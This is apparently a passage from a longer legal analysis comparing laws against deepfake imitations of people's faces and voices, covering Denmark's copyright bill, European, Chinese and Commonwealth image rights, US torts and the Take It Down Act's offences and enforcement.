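Denmark's government and six other parties agreed on 26 June 2025 to protect people against digital imitations by amending the Copyright Act. The culture ministry consulted on a draft from 7 July to 21 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture closes consultation on bill amending Copyright Act*. The ministry then sent a revised text to the European Commission, as EU countries must do with certain rules on online services. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, gives the notification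 number as 2025/0654/DK and says that the Commission issued comments on 3 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* calls the response an opinion, which overstates its weight. Under the article it cites, a government must take the Commission's comments into account as far as possible, but they do not block the law.

Many websites wrongly say that Denmark adopted a law in 2025 or early 2026, perhaps because several expected dates passed without one. The July 2025 draft had a starting date of 31 March 2026, and the revised text moved it to 1 July. Stampe did not introduce the bill in parliament until 8 October 2026, and she hoped that it would take effect on 1 January 2027. *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (The News International, 2026) noted that day that parliament still had to approve it. A vote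 remains unconfirmed, although Olson (2026), in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*, a sponsored article dated 7 December, refers to a "new deepfake regime".

According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the October bill follows the 2025 agreement and limits its exception for satire in the same way as the earlier drafts. Those drafts contain the detailed rules, though the ministry may have changed some of the wording after the Commission commented.

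### Section 73a: protection for everyone

Section 73a would forbid anyone to make available to the public a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's appearance, voice, way of moving or other physical characteristics without that person's consent. The right would last until 50 years after the year of the person's death, and foreigners would have it too.

Danish law already restricts the use of people's pictures in marketing, and the Criminal Code punishes those who improperly manipulate someone's appearance and share the result. According to the ministry's notes to the July 2025 draft, section 73a would also apply to non-commercial sharing and would not require proof of impropriety or intent, so even a person who shared a fake by accident would violate it.

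Under the notes, an imitation is "realistic" if people could confuse it with a genuine recording of the person. Discreet fangs or elf ears might not prevent confusion, but neon green skin and pink eyes would. A lifelike digital painting would fall outside the section because people can see that it is a painting. So would an imitation openly presented as digitally generated. The Danish right therefore depends on a risk of deception, while under the NO FAKES Act an AI label is no defence.

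The ban covers only publication, so people could still make imitations in private. They could also publish an imitation if the person imitated consented beforehand.

Section 73a would not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. This exception would not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, and the notes mention life, health, privacy, reputation and property. Under the notes, courts would consider how clear the joke is and whether the events shown could plausibly have happened, and would weigh the sharer's freedom of expression against the possible harm. The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the text Denmark sent to the Commission, would also allow imitations under two existing copyright exceptions, which mainly concern news reporting.

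### Section 65a: protection for performers

Danish performers can already stop people from recording their performances or publishing those recordings without permission, but they cannot stop imitations. Section 65a would let them object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of a performance. In Artisten's *AI has shed light on a loophole in the law for performers*, the Danish performers' representative Sara Indrio welcomed the proposal because technology had overtaken the law. In its notes, the ministry cites songs on streaming services that imitate musicians' voices exactly and compete with the musicians' own recordings. The proposal would not affect live tribute bands because their imitations are not digital.

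The section also covers "artists" whose acts do not interpret a literary or artistic work. The two protections overlap, so a singer could often use both, but they differ in important details.

| | Section 73a | Section 65a |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone, including foreigners | Performers and artists who are nationals or residents of a country in the European Economic Area |
| What people may not publish without consent | Realistic digital imitations of physical characteristics | Realistic digital imitations of a performance |
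| Duration | 50 years after the year of death | 50 years after the year of death |
| Satire | A separate exception with a misinformation limit | Copyright's usual exception for parody, caricature and pastiche |
| Money | Damages under general Danish law | Copyright's compensation rules |

Courts could order the removal of imitations that violated either section. The law firm Lindahl notes in *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* that neither section carries a criminal penalty, so injured people would have to bring their own civil cases.

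### Removal under the Digital Services Act

The Danish government says the rules are mainly meant to trigger platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online services. It does not expect most people to go to court. The DSA requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and a platform that leaves such content up after learning about it can lose its protection from liability.

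The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), explains that what counts as illegal depends on other EU and national laws. A Dane who reports a fake today may have to persuade the platform that it is defamatory, or that somebody manipulated the image "improperly". Under section 73a, they could report that it is a realistic imitation they never agreed to. A moderator can assess these claims more easily, though satire would still require judgement.

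A clearer legal ground does not guarantee that platforms will act. Danish experts interviewed by Tech Policy Press agreed that removal requests to large platforms such as Instagram and TikTok rarely work. One, Ask Hesby Holm of the organisation Digital Accountability, considered the DSA's removal rules unclear and said Google had been slow to act on complaints. The bill would also apply only in Denmark. LSJ's *Denmark proposes copyright laws to protect against deepfakes* reports the criticism that people in other countries might still see a fake after a platform has blocked it there.

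### Does a likeness belong in a copyright statute?

Supporters argue that the Copyright Act already provides a working legal framework. *Owning the self*, by the Nordic law firm Schjødt, cites the Act's tests for infringement, takedown procedures and remedies. Hesby Holm found the idea interesting because artists had had more success than ordinary citizens in getting material removed. The ministry argues that the Act already governs many of the photographs and recordings people use to make imitations.

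The machinery argument is weaker than it looks, because the DSA applies to content that is illegal under any national law. Denmark could put the same ban in another statute, and people could still report violations. The Copyright Act would be a better place for it only if platforms treated a complaint about a person's likeness as seriously as one about a pirated film, and it is too early to know whether they would. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) records that the Danish parliament's culture committee asked the minister in October 2025 to justify putting the rights in the Copyright Act.

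The committee was responding to the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who criticised the Danish plan and a similar Dutch one in Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*. Hugenholtz argues that copyright exists to create markets in which people pay to use creative material, and that a law meant to stop deepfakes should not turn them into something to license.

Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) develop this criticism in *Copyright or personality rights?*. They argue that copyright rewards creative choices, and that even the related rights of performers and record producers reward some contribution, whereas nobody chooses their face. Copyright's purpose, they add, is economic and cultural, while the protection of a person's image rests on human dignity. They warn that legislators who confuse the two may blur the boundaries of copyright, encourage people to sell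 their identities and neglect laws that already protect them better. They prefer to rely on a civil law such as Spain's 1982 act on honour, privacy and one's own image.

Their objection about limits on the right is less persuasive. They say that copyright has a list of specific exceptions, whereas courts decide disputes over a person's image by weighing the person's right against freedom of expression. But the Danish satire exception differs from ordinary copyright exceptions because the ministry wrote it to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, and told courts in its notes to do much the same weighing that the two scholars recommend.

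The drafts give mixed evidence on whether the proposed rules would turn identity into merchandise. The July 2025 notes say that people can transfer by agreement both their consent and the right to use an imitation later, which would allow a market. But the notes also say that "contractual license agreements" cannot cover personal characteristics. That term probably refers to Denmark's system of collective licensing, in which an organisation can license works on behalf of people who never joined it. Section 73a also lacks copyright's compensation rules. Hugenholtz's criticism therefore fits section 65a better, though performers already license their work and may welcome another thing to sell.

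Other critics doubt that Europe needs a new right. Portante and D'Alessandro (2026) argue in *Modern problems do not require modern solutions* that data protection, criminal law and personality rights already provide ways to act against deepfakes, and that newer EU laws add to them. Denmark's own notes list many such rules. These rules don't include a simple ban on publishing a realistic imitation without consent, but Denmark could adopt one without calling it copyright.

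### The three test cases under copyright law

**Case A.** If the sexual fake copies a selfie, the victim can send a copyright notice, whether or not the fake is labelled as AI. If it copies somebody else's photograph, or no particular photograph, the victim has no copyright claim. The Danish bill would help less than its publicity suggests because, under the July 2025 notes, a clear label takes the image outside section 73a, since viewers would not mistake it for real. A court might disregard a label that viewers could easily miss, and the section would cover anyone who reposted the image without the label. Otherwise the victim would have to rely on the Criminal Code, which punishes improperly making or sharing manipulated sexual material with a fine or up to six months in prison.

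**Case B.** The actor cannot use ordinary copyright because the clients own the recordings. The clients might sue over the copying of their files, but they would keep any money. In Denmark the actor would have a good claim under section 73a if listeners could confuse the clone with the actor's real voice. The actor could also get compensation under copyright rules through section 65a. That claim might be difficult because the advert does not imitate any particular earlier performance, but according to the notes, the protection of a performance includes the performer's voice. Even an advertiser that innocently bought the track from an agency would violate section 73a, which does not require intent.

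**Case C.** The minister probably owns no copyright in the footage that the satirist used. A broadcaster might own it and could complain, but the satirist could answer that the video was parody. Under section 73a, the minister would have to show that the video was misinformation capable of serious harm. The absurdity of the policy helps the satirist, because the test in the notes is whether the events could plausibly be real. A speech announcing that the government will rename the months would probably be safe, but one announcing that emergency rooms will close tonight might not be if some viewers could believe it and stay away. The satirist could avoid most of the risk by labelling the video clearly, though the label would weaken the joke. Stampe told B.T. that courts should decide whether satire is genuine or an excuse, and admitted that they would find it difficult. A platform that received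 a notice from the minister would have to decide whether to remove the video before a court had ruled.

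## The case for an inalienable personal right

Many critics of Denmark's bill want people to control their faces and voices but object to treating a likeness as something to trade. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, for example, would rely on civil laws about honour, privacy and image, which much of continental Europe already has. Under such laws, a likeness belongs to a person in roughly the way a reputation does. A German actor can let a perfume company use her photograph for a year, but she cannot transfer ownership of her likeness to the company.

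Supporters of an inalienable right appeal to self-determination and dignity. The argument from self-determination is that people who cannot decide how others use their image are partly under those others' control. The Georgia judges in *Pavesich* compared the man in the insurance advertisement to a slave with "a merciless master". The argument from dignity is that people need some respect from others to keep their sense of who they are, so a degrading fake can injure someone who has lost no money and whom nobody has misjudged. Both arguments count against letting people sell the right, because the person shown suffers the injury, whoever owns the right. If a singer sold all rights to her voice and the buyer used it to advertise a political party she despised, listeners would still recognize the voice as hers.

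### Post and Rothman's four interests

American courts hear both personal and commercial complaints under a single right of publicity. In *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, Post and Rothman (2020) argue that this has confused judges, because the right prohibits conduct without specifying the harm. They propose that courts identify which of four interests a claimant is defending and apply different requirements to each.

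Some claimants want to protect a performance. Hugo Zacchini was a human cannonball, and an Ohio television station broadcast his whole fifteen-second act on the news. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not shield the station. Zacchini's complaint, which had little to do with his face, was that people who had seen the act free at home were less likely to pay to see it at the fair. Post and Rothman would not require such a claimant to be famous, but would limit the claim to material derived from the performance itself. A studio could be liable to Tom Cruise for digitally reworking his footage from *Top Gun* for a sequel, but not, on this ground, for hiring an impersonator.

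Other claimants want to protect the commercial value of their identity. When General Motors used the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar's name in an advert, he complained that viewers would think he endorsed its cars. The television host Johnny Carson sued a company called Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, whose jokes might have reduced the commercial value of his name. A company may also use an identity without paying for it, as it normally would. Facebook users who were not famous made this claim after the company used their identities to advertise products to their friends.

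A claim to control one's likeness covers any use the person did not permit, whether or not it caused harm. Post and Rothman see the same idea in data protection law, which they trace to a 1983 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court on "informational self-determination". They warn that such a right could severely restrict the flow of information, since people already object to appearing in online directories and films.

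The fourth interest is dignity. The singer Tom Waits refused on principle to appear in adverts and felt humiliated when a Doritos advert used a voice like his. Post and Rothman would allow claims for such an injury only where a reasonable person would find the use highly offensive.

These distinctions affect what a court should award. A company that took a free endorsement should pay the market rate for it. That measure makes little sense for Waits, who would not have sold at any price. He needs compensation for distress. Someone who only wants control over their likeness mainly needs an order to stop. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, made a similar distinction in 1958, after a company put an amateur show-jumper's photograph on posters for a sexual tonic. The court refused to base his damages on a licence fee, because that would have implied he might have accepted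 the humiliation for money. It upheld an award of 10,000 marks for the injury to his personality.

Post and Rothman also think the division would help courts decide what people can transfer or leave to heirs. A performance is separate from the performer, much as a book is separate from its author, so selling rights in it is less troubling. Rothman would bar or severely limit transfers of the other rights while the person is alive.

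Treating likeness as a personal matter may not keep the right narrow. Lemley (2019), a Stanford law professor, shares Rothman's view that the American right has grown too broad but calls its history as a privacy right "not encouraging" for people who want to limit it. He points out that the early privacy right was itself a property right. The German personal right gives his doubt some support because it begins with a very broad ban.

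### Germany's consent rule

In 1898, two photographers broke into the room where the former chancellor Otto von Bismarck lay dead and took his picture. The scandal helped produce sections 22 and 23 of Germany's 1907 art copyright act, which are still in force. Under section 22, nobody may distribute or publicly display a person's picture without that person's consent. If the person accepted payment to pose, the law presumes consent in case of doubt. For ten years after a death, close relatives must consent instead. A "picture" is any depiction in which the person is recognisable, even if only to acquaintances. This includes drawings, so the rule can also cover synthetic likenesses.

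Section 23 lists four exceptions:

- pictures from contemporary history, which courts read as covering matters of public interest
- pictures in which people appear only incidentally in a landscape or other place
- pictures of meetings, processions and similar events
- pictures that nobody commissioned and that serve a higher interest of art

Even then, publication is unlawful if it violates a legitimate interest of the person shown. A newspaper may print a photo of a minister leaving parliament, but the exception does not automatically cover a photo of the same minister in a hospital bed. Unlawful publication is also a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison.

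The 1907 act does not mention voices, and it does not stop anyone from making and keeping a picture. Judges have filled such gaps with a general right of personality, which they derive from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free development. A Berlin court has applied that right to a cloned voice.

In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice held that the personality right protects commercial as well as personal interests, and that the commercial part passes to the heirs when the person dies. Marlene Dietrich's daughter had sued after the producer of a musical about Dietrich licensed her name and picture for merchandise and a special model of car. Heirs can claim damages but must respect the dead person's known or presumed wishes. In 2006 the court limited this commercial protection to ten years after death.

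The Dietrich ruling weakens the argument that a likeness must be ordinary property before anyone can earn money from it. Dietrich could not have sold the right to her likeness while alive, yet her daughter could recover compensation for the likeness's commercial use.

### France and China

Article 9 of the French Civil Code says that everyone has the right to respect for their private life, and lets judges order urgent measures to protect it. Valérie-Laure Benabou, a French legal scholar who contributed to the Columbia symposium volume by Binker Cosen and colleagues, explains that courts built the image right from this article case by case, although it does not mention images. Courts sometimes also protect the commercial value of a well-known person's image. The right normally ends at death.

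China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, explicitly bars people from giving up, transferring or bequeathing their personality rights, but lets them license their names and likenesses. Article 1019 forbids anyone to infringe a person's likeness by defacing it or by forging it with information technology. It also forbids making, using or publishing a likeness without consent, so it covers a fake even if its maker has shown it to nobody. A portrait's copyright owner needs the sitter's consent to publish it. In the United States, by contrast, the singer Debra Laws could not stop her label from licensing her recorded voice. Article 1023 of the Chinese code extends the protection to voices, and a Beijing court has applied it to an AI-generated voice.

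The code also requires courts to read unclear terms in a likeness licence in favour of the person shown. If the licence has no fixed term, either side can end it with reasonable notice. If it has one, the person shown can still end it early for a good reason, but may owe compensation. The exceptions include private study, unavoidable use in news reporting and the public interest, but not satire.

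### Data protection as a likeness claim

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Europeans another route. It treats a face, voice or name as personal data whenever it can identify someone. Whoever decides why and how to process that data needs a legal ground, such as consent. Benabou argues that a person who makes a deepfake must therefore tell the individual shown, and that the maker or the platform must delete it on request. The rules apply to platforms that operate in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. Complaining to a national data protection authority is free.

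The regulation does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity". A man who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop can probably rely on this exemption. He loses it if he posts the fake publicly. The European Court of Justice ruled this way in *Lindqvist* (2003), where a Swedish church volunteer had put details about her colleagues on a public web page. Sharing a fake in a small private chat is an intermediate case, and many school and workplace fakes circulate this way.

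Data protection law is also poorly suited to satire. Benabou notes that the GDPR has no specific exception for parody. Instead, it requires each country to reconcile data protection with free expression, so the treatment of parody varies across the EU. The regulation does not protect the dead either.

### Benabou's argument that Europe needs no new right

Portante and D'Alessandro doubt that Europe needs new law, and Benabou goes further, calling the Danish approach hazardous as well as unnecessary. She shares Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro's objection that nobody creates their own face, and adds several practical ones. If everyone owned an intellectual property right in their image, a photographer at an event with ten thousand people might face ten thousand owners. A father could sell his children's likenesses. Many social networks already require users to license everything they post,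 so a new right might pass to the companies. The right also wouldn't help the public recognise fakes, since a deceptive fake would be lawful if the owner consented to it.

In her view, personality rights, the GDPR and criminal law already give people enough grounds to sue. She would rather make platforms respond faster, make it easier for copyright owners and performers to prove copying, and write separate rules for the dead.

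Her objections to ownership are stronger than her claim that existing law suffices. She acknowledges that EU countries disagree about whether personality rights cover voices, whether people can license them and whether they survive death. She asks whether someone in France could remove a fake of a dead person by relying on an exclusive licence valid in Italy, and leaves the question open. She also dismisses Denmark's claim that platforms respond better to intellectual property complaints, although she says elsewhere that copyright owners have a procedural advantage over private individuals who want offensive content removed. Her social-network example applies to personality rights too, because a broad licence is a form of consent. The GDPR is more useful here because it lets people withdraw consent at any time.

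### Borrowed claims in the Commonwealth

England has no general right to one's image, so claimants have to fit their complaints into torts, or civil wrongs, that protect something else. Graeme Austin, who surveys Commonwealth law in a work by Binker Cosen and colleagues, calls the resulting protection piecemeal.

In 1960 an Australian court allowed a passing-off claim by two ballroom dancers whose picture a record company had put on an album sleeve, because buyers would think the dancers recommended the music. In 2015 the English Court of Appeal ruled for the singer Rihanna against a clothing chain that sold T-shirts with her photograph. She won because she was a fashion icon who had promoted the chain before, so shoppers might think she had approved the shirt. Austin doubts that passing off would help celebrities who appear in pornographic fakes, because few viewers would think the celebrities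 had endorsed them. A claim by a foreign film star with fans but no customers in Britain might also fail.

Misuse of private information grew out of the older claim for breach of confidence. The model Naomi Campbell won a case in 2004 after a newspaper published details of her treatment for drug addiction, with photographs of her outside a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. Publishing the photographs was unlawful because they added to the disclosure about her treatment. A photograph that only showed her in the street would not have been enough. The claim does not fit fakes easily because a fake discloses no real event, although English judges have said that information can be private whether or not it is true.

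Defamation law offers even less protection against a labelled fake. In *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995), a tabloid printed the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of pornographic models. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had created the images. The House of Lords held that a reasonable reader would have read the explanation, so the actors lost.

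Other Commonwealth courts have moved closer to the European position. In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court held that publishing a recognisable picture of a seventeen-year-old without her consent violated her right to her image under Quebec law, even though it was taken in a public place. South African courts treat appropriating someone's identity as a separate wrong and connect it to the constitutional protection of dignity. Indian judges have made the same connection in cases about deepfakes of film stars.

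### The UK government's plans

In March 2026, the UK government promised in its *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* to explore a new right. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the report found copyright and performers' rights inadequate against imitations, and one option is a "personality right". The law firm Wiggin says ministers also want to preserve legitimate uses of the technology. They have not said whether people could sell the right, which would decide whether it was a personal right or property.

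The government planned to open a consultation in the summer, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), but whether it has opened is unconfirmed. Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026) reports that about 5,000 performers, including Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen, signed an open letter in early December asking for new protection. Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, a petition from the performers' union Equity, describes enforcement of copyright and data protection rules as "completely lacking". If that is right, Benabou's confidence in existing law would be hard to extend to Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU.

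The MP Chi Onwurah would build on data protection instead. Her proposal, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, would ban digital twins of people, including deepfakes, without their explicit consent as the UK GDPR defines it. She planned to present the bill on 9 September under a procedure that gives backbenchers ten minutes to introduce an idea and rarely produces a law.

### Strangers and licensees

A right that cannot be sold need not give weaker protection against strangers than property does. Germany's consent rule binds everyone, including people who have no contract with the person shown, and a claimant can stop publication without proving falsity, fame or financial loss. The NO FAKES Act would also prevent living people from selling their right, without weakening their claims against strangers.

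The bar on selling the right mainly affects licensees, who may be unable to sue a competitor. This was the concern in Haelan. Courts have let some licensees sue anyway. In 1986 the German Federal Court of Justice let a company that held the pop singer Nena's merchandising rights recover a fee from an unlicensed seller, without deciding whether the right to her image was transferable. The actors Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones sold exclusive wedding photographs to *OK!* magazine for £1 million, and its rival *Hello!* published pictures taken by an intruder. The House of Lords let *OK!* sue for breach of confidence, while denying that it was creating an "image right".

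A licensee's greater risk is that the person changes their mind. A studio might pay less for permission to use a digital double if its lead actor could revoke that permission halfway through a film, so performers would bear part of the cost. Supporters of a personal right can reply that a person who has become ashamed of a use ought to have some way to end it, and China's compensation rule shares the loss between the two sides.

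Personal rights have weaknesses against strangers, but these come from rules other than inalienability. American platforms would keep their Section 230 immunity if Congress classed the right as privacy rather than intellectual property. In the EU, copyright owners can use harmonised procedures for seizing copies and obtaining information, and can require some platforms to block files they have already reported. German courts award money for non-financial harm only when the violation is serious. A legislature could give a personal right better procedures and fixed damages without making it saleable. *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image* (Karabegovic, 2026) finds that EU law already protects people more broadly than American law against fakes on social media, though neither removes the structural obstacles to enforcement.

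### The three test cases under personal rights

**Case A.** The victim has a strong claim in Germany because they are recognisable in the image, they did not consent, and no exception plausibly applies. The caption does not change this. A court could order the image's removal and would probably consider the violation serious enough for compensation. In China, the fake falls under the ban on forging a likeness. The victim could also demand deletion under the GDPR, since the account holder posted the image publicly and the household exemption therefore does not apply. For all these claims against the maker, the victim must identify them. In England, the caption would probably defeat a defamation claim, as the explanation did in *Charleston*, and passing off would fail because the victim has no trade to protect. The victim would have to argue that a sexual image is private even when it is fake,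 or rely on intimate-image law.

**Case B.** The German actor could rely on the general right of personality to claim the fee the company should have paid. The clients' copyright in the old recordings would not defeat that claim, though a contract in which the actor agreed to this kind of reuse might. Post and Rothman's scheme produces a similar result. The actor could defend two of its four interests without being famous, because the company took a service it would normally have bought and made the clone from real performances. An English court would ask whether the public knew the voice well enough to assume an endorsement, and the answer is probably no for a working actor whom few listeners could name.

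In Case C, the German satirist can invoke section 23 because a minister's speech concerns contemporary history, but the realism of the video is a problem. In 2005 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a satirical photomontage of Ron Sommer, a former head of Deutsche Telekom, whose face had been subtly altered. It held that free expression does not protect a manipulated picture that viewers take for a true one. The minister could therefore win if viewers could not tell that the video was fake. In France the satirist might face prosecution, because the Criminal Code punishes publishing AI-generated images or words of a person without consent unless the fakery is obvious or disclosed. The satirist is safer in England, where a public speech about policy is not private information and the minister is not selling anything. That leaves a claim in defamation, which is available only if the absurd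 policy would damage the minister's reputation among people who believed the video.

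## The case for laws aimed at specific harms

Property rights and personal rights both broadly ban publishing realistic fakes without consent, then make exceptions for satire, news and art. Some lawyers and campaigners instead want the law to punish specific harms, such as sexual abuse, fraud and damaging lies, whatever tools the offender used, and otherwise leave people free to depict one another. A film-maker who recreated a dead president's voice would then need no exception, because no rule would forbid the recreation. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page by the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, supports a bill against sexual fakes partly because its "specificity" keeps online speech safe from censorship.

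Fraud law already targets a specific harm. A criminal who clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for bail money commits fraud, just as a skilled mimic would. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, has a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update the rule to address advertising systems that may spread such scams, according to Newsroom America (2026).

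But fraud law protects the person who loses money. The grandson, whose voice the criminal copied, has no fraud claim and would have to use defamation or one of the privacy torts.

### Defamation and the labelled fake

In most American states, someone suing for defamation must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, that it harmed their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. A picture can count as a statement. In *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a woman's defamation verdict against a deputy sheriff, a colleague who had altered a photograph of her so that she seemed to be exposing her breasts and emailed it to others.

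An unlabelled sexual fake easily meets most of these requirements. Viewers recognise the person, posting the image communicates it to others, and the apparent conduct may damage the person's reputation. A label makes it harder to show that anyone made a false statement of fact. Courts consider how a reasonable viewer would understand the whole publication, and that viewer would not take a picture captioned "made with AI" to mean that the scene took place. The soap actors in *Charleston* lost for much the same reason.

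The label helps only if viewers would notice it, and only while it stays attached. Someone who crops it out and reposts the image has made a new publication, which may be defamatory even though the original was not.

The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove only that the defendant was careless. Public officials and other public figures must prove "actual malice". Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), this means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite.

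The maker of a fake video always knows that the events in it never happened, but courts have required more than that knowledge to find actual malice in satire. *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004) concerned a newspaper spoof in which a judge detained a six-year-old over a book report. The Texas Supreme Court asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that readers could reasonably take the story as fact. A satirist who honestly expected everyone to see the joke can therefore win even if some people missed it. The actual malice rule also protects people who repost a fake of a politician because they believe it, unless they had serious doubts.

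### False light, private facts and emotional distress

False light resembles defamation but does not require damage to reputation. The claimant must show that the defendant gave wide publicity to a false portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. The claim could cover a fake image of someone weeping at a funeral they never attended, even though the image would not make anyone think less of them. Like defamation, false light is weak against a clearly labelled fake, because the publisher has not portrayed anything falsely. Sending the image to a few colleagues may not count as wide publicity, and some states, including Texas and Florida, do not recognise the claim.

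A claim for disclosure of private facts has the opposite problem. It applies to people who publicise true, intimate information of no legitimate public concern. The traditional American claim requires a real fact, and a fake nude reveals nothing true about the victim's body because the software invented it. Many victims would say that the image exposes them anyway.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress does not depend on whether the image is true or false, so it is the best fit for a sexual fake that is labelled as fake. The claimant must prove that the defendant's extreme and outrageous conduct caused severe distress, and that the defendant intended that distress or was reckless about causing it. Judges set a high standard for both outrageousness and distress. A defendant who shared the image in a group the victim did not belong to might also argue that they never meant the victim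 to see it.

Public figures face another obstacle when they sue for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the magazine had printed a parody advert in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print labelled it a parody, not to be taken seriously. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the advert, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The US Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by a publication like this one without proving a false statement of fact made with actual malice. A label that defeats a public figure's defamation claim will therefore usually defeat the distress claim too.

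These torts give victims little recourse against the platform, because Section 230's exception for intellectual property does not cover them. The victim also has to find the defendant and pay a lawyer. Legislators wrote intimate-image laws largely to get around these difficulties.

### The Take It Down Act's offences

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate images online without consent, whether they are real or fake. The offences took effect on 19 May 2025. If the image is a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person and that:

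- the person did not consent to its publication
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational

Because actual harm is enough, a man who posts a fake to amuse his friends can be guilty even if he meant the woman in it no harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 18 months for threatening to publish a fake. Courts must also order convicted publishers to pay restitution to the victim. Separate offences for images of children carry higher maximum sentences.

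The Act defines a digital forgery as an image that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. It does not mention labels, so a defendant could argue that nobody would mistake a captioned image for a real one. Prosecutors could reply that the definition concerns the depiction, not the text beside it. That seems the better reading for a caption, but it is less convincing for large lettering across the picture.

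The meaning of "publish" is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for Congress, suggests that sending an image to one person by email or direct message might not count. At least one federal court has read similar language more broadly. If judges find the word ambiguous, they may read it in the defendant's favour, as they often do with criminal statutes.

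### The 48-hour removal duty

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal of intimate images. The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host material from users, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not cover email or internet access providers.

The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign a request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. An electronic signature is enough. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear. An altered copy or a new fake would need another request.

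The Take It Down Act is stricter on speed than the NO FAKES Act, which would set no fixed deadline. It also gives less protection to the person who posted the image, because it provides no right to a counter-notice and does not penalise people who send false requests. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, because the facts made it look unlawful, is not liable for the mistake. A cautious company therefore has good reason to delete an image before investigating the request.

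It is unclear whether the removal duty covers fakes. The criminal part of the Act refers separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service sets out arguments on both sides. The argument for including fakes looks stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Platforms might also claim that Section 230 still protects them, since the Act does not explain how the two laws interact.

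### Enforcement so far

The FTC enforces the removal duty. It wrote to at least 15 large companies on 11 May 2026 to remind them of the deadline. FTC (2026) announced the start of enforcement and a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests. The next day the agency warned a dozen companies, which JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) identifies as sites that digitally undress people. The FTC told them to comply immediately but added that it had not formally determined that they had broken the law.

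Platforms risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). If each ignored request counted as one violation, a site that ignored 100 would owe up to $5.3 million. Victims would not receive the money as damages, and the removal provisions do not give them an express right to sue the platform. On 23 September the FTC was still asking the public for complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

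Prosecutors have been more active. The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was James Strahler of Ohio, who harassed numerous victims with threats and sexual images, both real and AI-generated. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* gives his sentence as 15 years. That sentence is a poor guide to the Act's penalties, because the Act's maximum for fakes of adults is two years and Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

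Two arrests in May 2026 better illustrate what the Act adds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Cornelius Shannon allegedly posted at least 360 albums of sexual deepfakes showing about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez allegedly posted about 113 albums showing about 50. Most of the victims prosecutors describe were performers or politicians, but Hernandez's allegedly included women who were not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

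In June, federal agents used the Act to seize CFAKE.com and a related domain, which together had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that American investigators then shared evidence with French authorities, who arrested someone in Nice. A private claimant could hardly have organised police work across three countries, and even a successful lawsuit against one uploader would have left the site running.

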